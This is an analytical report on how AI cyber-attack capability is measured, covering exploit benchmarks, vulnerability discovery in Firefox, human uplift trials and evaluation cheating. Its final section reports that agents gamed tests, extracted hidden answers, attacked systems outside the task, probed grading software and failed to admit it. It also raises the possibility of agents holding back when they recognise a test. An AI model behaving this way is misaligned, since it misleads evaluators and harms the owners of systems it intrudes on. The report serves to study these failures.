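AI defenders are cheaper than people and testers can reset them, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If the attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the attacker may be weaker or the defender stronger. Testers could keep one defender fixed while they compare attackers, and then test a fixed attacker against newer defenders. They would also need to keep running the undefended version, because an agent that fails on a defended range may lack the skills for the attack or may only be too conspicuous to finish it. A developer would be unwise to treat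 conspicuousness as a lasting limitation.

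## Testing models on real software and devices

A simulated network, with or without defenders, depends on its designer's assumptions about what a company looks like. Testers can avoid that problem by giving a model real products, such as a retail phone, the current release of a browser or a database that thousands of companies use. Nobody has planted flaws in these products, and their makers have spent years removing the ones they knew about.

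Evaluators moved to real software and devices partly because models had saturated earlier tests, and partly because it was unclear what a high score on known flaws meant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from ExploitBench, on which the model scored 100%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the V8 flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that one to run its own code.

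In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, so Anthropic built a harder test from old flaws in the Firefox browser (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of these flaws, but the researchers couldn't tell how much it was recalling from memory. They therefore asked it to search the current version of Firefox for new flaws, which it could not have read about.

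Finding new flaws is strong evidence of a model's ability, but the number found is a poor measure of it. Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that an AI agent found one vulnerability in the SQLite database in 2024, that researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and that Google's agent found about 20 that summer. He sees a steady trend, and there probably is one, but the teams searched different software with different tools and budgets, so comparing the counts reveals little about how fast the models improved. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for instance because the faulty code never runs in the product as people use it.

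Testers who use real products, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, also work without a known solution. They can't be sure how hard a task is or whether it is possible, and the product's next update may make the task harder or easier.

### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular spent six months building *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark meant to give comparable scores from tests on real products, and published the design in June 2026. Each challenge fixes the system under attack, the objective, and the agent's starting position, including its tools, information and budget, but the agent chooses its own route. In one challenge, the agent must produce a data file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't. In another, the agent is given a real phone and an app with no special permissions, and must copy a file from the phone's downloads folder.

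Since nobody knows the solution, Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it and rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The estimate depends on things such as the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how closely other researchers have examined the target and how often they have found flaws. It also depends on how many steps an attack would probably take and how strong the defences are. For a phone, the assessors start from the score of the nearest piece of software, such as its browser, and multiply it by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings.

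After the runs, the assessors compare their predictions with what the models managed. Any one prediction may be badly wrong, so Irregular sensibly draws conclusions only from the whole suite. But if the assessors move a challenge to an easier band because a model solved it, the bands will come to reflect how easily current models solve the challenges and be less useful as an independent scale.

As in a capture-the-flag task, the agent must recover a hidden value, so a computer can confirm a complete success. Partial success is harder to detect. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* compares Irregular's solution to tripwires. For example, a phone's browser cannot legitimately discover which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past one of the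 browser's restrictions, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw. The name's absence is much weaker evidence, since the model may have broken a restriction without coming across that app.

Experts then read the records of the runs to judge incomplete attacks. They give credit for finding a promising part of the system to attack, discovering a real flaw or building part of an exploit. A language model helps with the reading to save time on long records, using criteria based on a sample that the experts have already graded. It can't declare an attack successful without evidence from the target system. Partial credit depends on the experts' judgement, unlike credit for a recovered flag.

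Irregular deals with updates by taking dated snapshots of the benchmark, which record the challenges, software versions, settings, checks and grading rules. But it advises against comparing a model tested in June with one tested on the same snapshot in September, because flaws in the software may have become public in between. A tester who wants to compare a new model with last year's therefore has to rerun the old model alongside the new one, which doubles the work and is possible only if the old model is still available.

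### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, Irregular published results for two OpenAI models on the same snapshot. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular also ran two older suites. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios, and the Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks in three fields.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
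|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The improvement on FrontierCyber is much too large to be luck, but success rates didn't consistently fall as the challenges got harder. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the assessors misjudged many of the challenges, or what makes a system hard for a model differs from what makes it hard for a human expert. Some bands may also have more challenges that use old software with known flaws, which FrontierCyber includes alongside current versions. Because of these challenges, not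 all of Astra's 86 successes were new discoveries.

Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. If these had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have failed all seven about 3% of the time, assuming the results were independent, so they probably were harder. But a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about 21% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Astra would fail against another hardened product.

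Astra's two gains over Sol in the Atomic suite, in network attacks and exploitation, were small because Sol had little room left for improvement. In evasion, both models succeeded only about half the time, and Astra was not meaningfully better. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic tasks at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two fields, the two tasks it never solved must both have been about evasion. With so few tasks, the evasion result may reflect those two tasks as much as evasion ability in general. It still fits the earlier finding that a model can take over an unmonitored network without having learned to avoid detection.

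The detailed cases show how much the configuration matters. Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' JavaScript and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On a real, up-to-date phone with nothing disabled, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This flaw gives an attacker far less than control of the phone.

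Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", which is a problem when comparing its conclusion with OpenAI's own results for the same model.

### OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system kernel. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but OpenAI did not allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because a human researcher working with an agent usually tells it where to look and stops it wasting days on a dead end.

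After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. An automatic check would have recorded the first attempt as a complete success, and it took people who knew the browser to notice the missing protections.

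In the second test, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine. This is privilege escalation, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. OpenAI's announcement on 1 September says that Astra combined several flaws, while its system card two days later says that Astra found several and used one. Both describe a working attack on a hardened kernel, but readers can't tell which account is right because OpenAI is withholding the product names and technical details until the maintainers have had time to fix the flaws.

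The same model broke into two hardened targets in OpenAI's tests but no fully hardened ones in Irregular's. Both reports could be true for several reasons.

Irregular and OpenAI may have attacked different products. Irregular tried phones, databases and other systems, and doesn't name the fully hardened ones that withstood its attacks. Even where both companies attacked a browser, the tests weren't equivalent, because the sandbox was off in Irregular's published case, while OpenAI's attack had to get through the sandbox.

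They also gave the model different resources. OpenAI reports that Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet. OpenAI's own tests allowed web access, supplied the targets' source code and let Astra divide the work among as many as 64 copies of itself, called subagents. If all 64 had worked throughout the first 29 hours, the browser exploit would have taken more than 1,800 hours of agent time. Neither company reports a comparable figure for Irregular's challenges.

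Targets described as "hardened" vary widely in difficulty. A kernel with every protection enabled may still be easier to attack from a user account than a locked phone is from across a room. OpenAI says it ran "several" evaluations of this kind but describes only two, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

The reports are compatible if read as answers to different questions. OpenAI showed that Astra can break some hardened software given plenty of time and computing power, and cited these tests when it ruled that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Irregular found that, under its own test conditions, the model doesn't do so routinely across a range of products. To find out how much of the difference comes from resources, somebody would have to test Astra on the seven Elite challenges with OpenAI's set-up. This would be fairly cheap by the field's standards, since the challenges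 already exist.

### Confirming what a model has found

There is no answer key for a new flaw, so someone has to confirm that it is real. Anthropic's work on Firefox, which began with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, is the best-documented example because Mozilla, the browser's maker, has published its own account.

Within 20 minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Three Anthropic researchers each reproduced it on a separate virtual machine running the latest version of Firefox, then sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix. By then, the model had found another 50 inputs that crashed the browser. Three people checking each finding couldn't keep up, and Ben Asher and colleagues say Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not be security problems.

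Anthropic's red team submitted 112 reports after a two-week search of nearly 6,000 Firefox files. Mozilla judged 22 to be vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 or so were ordinary crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A developer that counted every reproducible crash as a vulnerability would therefore have exaggerated its model's success about fivefold. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirms that Mozilla's engineers validated the findings, which makes the count of 22 more trustworthy than most developers' claims about their models.

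Mozilla then built its own system for finding flaws with AI. Earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. In the new system, an agent has to write a test case and run it, so it can discard suspicions that it can't reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how staff then remove duplicates of known bugs, assess how serious each new one is, and write and test a fix. Removing duplicates also matters for measurement, because one mistake in the code can cause dozens of different crashes.

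Other organisations have had less success in filtering out false alarms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the internet company Cloudflare warned that Claude Mythos Preview still produced many false positives, especially in software written in C and C++. Much of Firefox is also written in C++, so the language can't fully explain why Mozilla had better results. Part of the reason is probably that Mozilla insisted on a working test case.

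Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error because it assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort, and it generally doesn't build an exploit to check. This rule helps protect users because engineers can spend their time fixing bugs instead of arguing about whether they are exploitable, but it makes the ratings less useful for judging what the model could do for an attacker.

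Anthropic had tested exploitation separately with Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model the flaws it had found and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. In several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, the model succeeded with only two flaws, although most of the vulnerabilities it had found were rated high severity. The test version of Firefox had no sandbox, and Ben Asher and colleagues accept that the real browser's defences would have stopped both attacks.

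The twelvefold rise from 22 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 to 271 bugs with Mythos Preview also can't be credited to the model alone. Mozilla says its methods improved a great deal as well as the models, and it searched with more people and for longer. Counting by CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, would put Opus 4.6 ahead. Each of the 22 vulnerabilities had its own number, but Mozilla groups bugs that it reports internally, so the 271 fell under only three numbers, which also covered bugs found in other ways.

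The records of failed attempts were useful too. Human researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by a particular method, and Mozilla had responded by changing the browser's design instead of fixing each case. Its staff found many attempts to use the same method in the agents' logs, all of which had failed. In a benchmark score, these would have counted only as failures, but somebody who knew the browser could see from them that the design change was working.

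### Where hard problems come from

Tests of exploitation work best with serious, real, unpublished flaws, which are expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit such flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would require buying information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised the problem with a frontier AI company, it replied that its model could use the open internet to find new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

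At those prices, the 41 flaws needed for a benchmark the size of ExploitBench would cost about $2 million to $4 million, on top of the cost of building a test environment and running a model. Running Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost only about $25,000. The prices are Canal's estimate alone, and the cost of a zero-day depends heavily on the product. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the flaws would cost more than the computing. A buyer also can't be certain that the seller hasn't sold the same flaw to someone else.

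Using models to find the flaws is much cheaper, as the Firefox work shows, and the AI company's suggestion has some merit if it means searching copies of software in a laboratory. The same would not be true of running a model against other people's live systems. But flaws that a model has found are a limited test of discovery, because at least one model can already find them. They can't show how a later model would do on flaws that every current model misses. They are more useful for testing whether a model can write an exploit, which Opus 4.6 found much harder than finding the flaws.

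OpenAI has a similar benchmark, Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges based on flaws in software that runs programs, reads files or controls network traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so the models can't have taken those answers from published reports. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

Testers can also write new software, which they can keep secret indefinitely because nobody else uses it. SRE-Bench consists of 262 program files derived from 19 private programs, and the model has to work out what each file does without seeing the source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol. The test therefore had little room left to show further improvement when it first appeared in an OpenAI system card. Private programs are also unlikely to have had years of scrutiny from outside security researchers, which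 is a large part of why a real browser is hard to attack.

### How disclosure uses up a test

A flaw in a real product endangers its users until somebody fixes it, so a tester who finds one has a duty to tell the maintainers. The security industry normally gives maintainers time before publishing the details. Tech Brew puts the customary period at 90 days.

The duty to report flaws makes testing harder. An unreported flaw is an ideal test question because no model can have read the answer. Once the maintainers publish a fix, models may have read about the flaw, as with any other public one. Testers can still use the old version, but they are then measuring whether a model can exploit a known flaw. If the flaw was the only practical way in, the challenge may be impossible on the fixed version.

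Keeping the flaw secret would preserve the test but leave millions of people exposed to anyone else who found it. With models finding flaws this quickly, somebody else may well find it. OpenAI is already reporting the flaws behind Sandbox Bench, so the benchmark will lose much of its value as a test of unknown vulnerabilities when the fixes come out. A duty to disclose can also arise from a test that was meant to involve only published flaws. During its trial of 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported, and OpenAI had to start disclosing those too.

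Maintainers can also receive more reports than they can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Outside security firms check the findings before disclosure, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts unchecked crashes and hypotheses separately as "candidates". Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, while more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

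Anthropic says it tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. It aims to share details of the most serious flaws after 30 days and of the rest after 45, or around the release of a fix. Anthropic seems to have shortened these limits, since the security company VulnCheck quoted a 90-day limit from the same policy in June. VulnCheck complained then that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic revealing them, and that another 168 would reach it within a month.

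Anthropic had some reason to hesitate, because publishing an unfixed flaw warns the software's users but also tells attackers where to look. A model that can turn the published description into an exploit increases that risk. A longer limit before publication gives a volunteer more time to write the fix, but it also gives anyone who has found the flaw independently, perhaps with the same model, more time to exploit it.

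## Measuring how much a model helps a human attacker

In nearly all the tests described so far, an agent works by itself. A high score shows that the agent can do the task, but not how much it helps the person running it, who might have managed without it or might use it too poorly to benefit much. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, point out that testers have mostly studied AI on capture-the-flag tasks without human players, although people are just as likely to work with it. Human uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with a model's help, so measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

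Testing a model alone can overestimate what people can do with its help. In a biology experiment reported in *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

### How an uplift study works

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, as in medicine. Researchers recruit people at the skill levels they want to study and randomly assign each person to work with or without the model. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the model. With small groups it's safer to randomise novices and skilled people separately, since otherwise most of the skilled people might end up in one group by chance.

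An early study by Meta had no separate control group. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 31 offensive-security experts and 31 technical staff without security experience hacked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the Llama 3 model as well. In the second hour they had more practice and were probably more tired, and the design can't separate these effects from the model's. Recruitment was also inefficient. Of 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible, 85 got an appointment and 62 finished. All 62 worked for one technology company.

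The meaning of "uplift" depends on which tools the control group can use. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. Some studies allowed the control group only basic web search, while others provided human experts or other software. A model may help much more than a search engine but little more than last year's free chatbot. Control participants can also cheat, because a chatbot is much easier to get hold of than an experimental drug. Cheating makes the groups more alike and so hides uplift. The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that researchers can exclude the data of anyone who confesses. However, this may exclude the most resourceful people in the group.

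Participants also need time to learn the tool. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for someone new to generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months' practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand or record each person's experience and adjust for it. Participants know whether they have the model, so some of the measured gain may come from people trying harder because they expect the AI to help. The model may also change. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update.

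The number of participants determines how small an effect the study can detect. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose 30% of novices complete an attack without a model and 48% complete it with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.18² = 111 people.

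The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 40 people in each group, the gain would have to be about 30 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, so a typical one could reliably detect only a large effect.

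### RAND's trial

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial with attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. The models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants had eight hours for challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Together, the challenges formed three complete attack chains.

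| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates for completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed, but the models may still have helped. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals or group sizes, but the earlier example shows how wide an interval could be. With 40 novices in each group and completion rates of 30% and 48%, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points, which is consistent both with no help and with more than doubling the completion rate.

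The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker, because it combines the uncertainty in both gains. If all the groups were about that size, the 13-point gap between the gains would be uncertain by roughly 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues note that other studies also found that AI narrowed differences in skill, but they rightly describe their own evidence for this pattern as limited.

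The harder chains are even less useful for measuring uplift, because almost nobody finished them and a count of completions leaves out partial progress. The researchers also looked at the individual questions within each chain and found that AI helped novices most on the first ones. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both.

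The speed figures cover only the participants who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, the finishers in the AI group were less able on average than those in the control group, and the comparison would understate how much AI speeds up any one person.

Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those (about a fifth of the AI group) had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards helped people, and someone with a reliable way around the refusals might have got more help.

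*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, got a somewhat clearer result by counting steps instead of completed attacks. ("Script kiddies" are unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools.) 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either code from mid-2025 models or only the internet. Those with the models' code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers instead combined the results task by task, a random person with AI had a 59% chance of beating a random person without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no effect. They suspect that eight tasks were too few.

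### Do novices gain more than experts?

Che and colleagues found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who worked both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better next time even without help.

A competition on the Hack The Box training platform included much stronger hackers. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 120 teams using AI agents, under human oversight, with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams had a 3.2-fold advantage in solving challenges across all participants, but only a 1.69-fold advantage among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

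The results for speed were nearly the opposite. The top AI teams finished challenges several times faster than the top human-only teams, but AI teams as a whole were marginally slower. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) described the same competition as good news mainly for experts. Whether novices or experts gain more therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure successes or completion time.

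Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, so some of the 3.2-fold advantage presumably reflects differences between the teams that did and those that didn't. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so many were probably casual entrants, and a team that can connect an agent to the platform may be more capable to begin with. RAND's trial is smaller, but its random assignment avoids this self-selection.

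### The same challenges with agents

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND reported that its researchers had repeated the challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only a little, to deal with frozen programs.

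| | Trial with people | Rerun with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the hacking | 157 novices and technical users, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code, run by RAND's researchers |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |
| Control group | People without AI | None |

RAND concludes that people with no cyber expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, because no new novices were recruited for the rerun. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions and could tell a frozen program from a slow one. RAND accepts that some people may still find installing and running the agent daunting, but adds that a chatbot can help with that.

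The inference is still reasonable, because the agents needed so little help that a novice would have had few opportunities to spoil the result. In at least one real case, an apparently unskilled attacker used agents to breach at least 14 companies (Help Net Security, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, 2026). But nobody can calculate from the rerun what proportion of novices would succeed.

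The rerun also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. Running the 2025 models as agents would have shown how much each change contributed. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so not every run started from a clean system.

### What a doubling means

Suppose four of 40 novices complete an attack without a model (10%), and eight of another 40 complete it with one (20%). The absolute gain is 10 percentage points, and the ratio is two. These invented cases show why a reader needs both figures:

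| Success without the model | Success with the model | Absolute gain | Ratio | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 100 |

The absolute gain can be used to estimate how many more attacks would succeed, but only if the number of attempts is known. The ratio can be used to estimate how much an existing problem would grow, even without that number. For example, if such attackers now break into 200 companies a year, doubling their success rate would raise that to 400. But "twofold uplift" on its own could describe either of the first two rows, which differ tenfold in extra successes.

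Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. If three people in the control group had succeeded instead of four, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.7, but the absolute gain only from 10 points to 12.5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. An absolute gain, however, doesn't show the starting rate, so RAND's 18-point gain for novices could be nearly a tripling, from 10% to 28%, or an increase of less than a third, from 60% to 78%.

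Neither figure measures risk by itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. With 1,000 attackers making two attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $50,000 of damage per success, the annual damage is $10 million. Raising the success rate to 20% brings it to $20 million, and if the model also attracts 500 new attackers, it reaches $30 million. An uplift study can't measure the increase in attackers, because its participants attack when the researchers tell them to. RAND's onboarding result suggests that this increase could matter, since people who get through the first steps may be more likely to carry on.

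### Volunteers, delays and defenders

Critics object that the participants are not criminals. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to use stand-ins, such as students and professionals, whose motives and incentives differ from those of real attackers. Since both groups in a trial contain the same kinds of people, this distorts the result only if motive changes how much the model helps, which it may well do. A criminal can practise for months and has more reason than a volunteer to persist after a refusal, so the trial would underestimate how much the model helps. However, a criminal's target may have defenders, which could make the trial an overestimate. Records of real misuse, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, show what attackers try to do, but they have no control group, so researchers can't tell what the same people would have achieved without the model.

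The delay is a more serious problem. Nine months passed between the start of RAND's trial and the report that agents had solved its challenges. A tester can rerun a benchmark on a new model in days, but an uplift study needs new participants. Testers can partly reduce the delay by reusing the tasks and the control group's results and recruiting people only for the new model, since people without AI change much more slowly than models do. Paskov and colleagues also report proposals that developers guarantee a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, which would prevent updates from affecting the result but would not make it more current.

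AI also helps defenders, which a trial of attackers alone does not measure. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, criticise the usual focus on peak attacking ability under generous budgets, and compare offensive and defensive agents by cost. In a British government pilot, AI found vulnerabilities that departments then confirmed, and the departments fixed all the critical ones, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. But CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argues that if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. A trial could compare the gains to each side by giving AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither, but it would need many more participants than RAND's trial.

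### When the agent does nearly all the work

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will pass around models without guardrails, as script kiddies do with hacking tools. If an agent needs almost no help, its user's knowledge hardly matters, and a novice's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the novice's own. Almost no novice succeeded alone on RAND's harder challenges, so the uplift there would be close to the agent's success rate. That rate can be measured by testing the agent, which costs far less than a trial with 157 people.

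Uplift studies are still useful where people contribute something. Somebody has to choose the target and turn stolen data into money, and capture-the-flag tasks include neither. Skilled attackers matter even more. To find out whether an expert with an agent achieves more than the agent alone, researchers would have to include an agent-only group. Such a study would be expensive because experts' time is expensive, and RAND's trial studied less skilled people.

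The control group also becomes harder to choose as agents spread, since "without AI" will describe fewer real attackers. Researchers could instead compare each new model with the previous one, but they could then miss a large change that builds up in small steps. If four successive models each raised the success rate by a fifth, the rate would slightly more than double without any single step looking alarming. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could measure the whole increase by also keeping a fixed comparison group without AI.

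## When agents cheat on tests or act outside them

Any estimate based on an agent's success rate, including an estimate of uplift, assumes that the agent succeeded by doing the task and failed because it couldn't. The test overstates the agent's ability if the agent scores without using the skill being tested, for example by finding the answer in the test software, and understates it if the agent recognises the test and holds back. An agent that attacks systems outside the test can cause an error in either direction. It may waste its budget on someone else's server and fail a task it could have done, or it may get the answer by a route the testers never meant to measure. The owner of the attacked system also has to deal with the intrusion.

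### Three time horizons for one model

The clearest figures on cheating come from software engineering. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

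The estimate depends on what METR does with the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the position of the fitted curve. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

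Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in eight, fails honestly in six and cheats in six. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success and 57% (8 out of 14) if they discard those runs. They want to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating. The answer is 40% if it would have failed all six of the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if it would have solved them all. Discarding the runs gives a good estimate only if those six tasks were about as hard for the model as the other 14. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, 57% is too high.

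METR's usual rule can therefore err only by underestimating what a model can do. This makes it a cautious measure of what a model has demonstrated, but a poor one for a developer who wants to know whether the model might be dangerous. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and the model may find another loophole. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a rerun with stricter instructions is a slightly different test.

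METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion was reasonable, but because METR's own test had failed, its outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's results.

### Cheating on hacking tasks

Cheating is harder to define when the task is to break into something, because hackers look for routes that the designers didn't intend. Earlier tests had credited or penalised models for using the "wrong" flaw. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules prohibit. A model may attack the target but not the software that marks the test, although both may take real skill. Either skill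 would be useful to a criminal, so a zero for cheating doesn't show that the model can't hack.

AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for attempts to cheat, and found some by all five models it examined. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At that rate, someone checking five runs of each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in AISI's suite would need to find about 50 runs that included an attempt to cheat.

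Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, helps only sometimes. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

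AISI therefore checks the records by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. That is about as much as any tester can claim, but AISI would make the same claim if its reviewers had missed a case of cheating.

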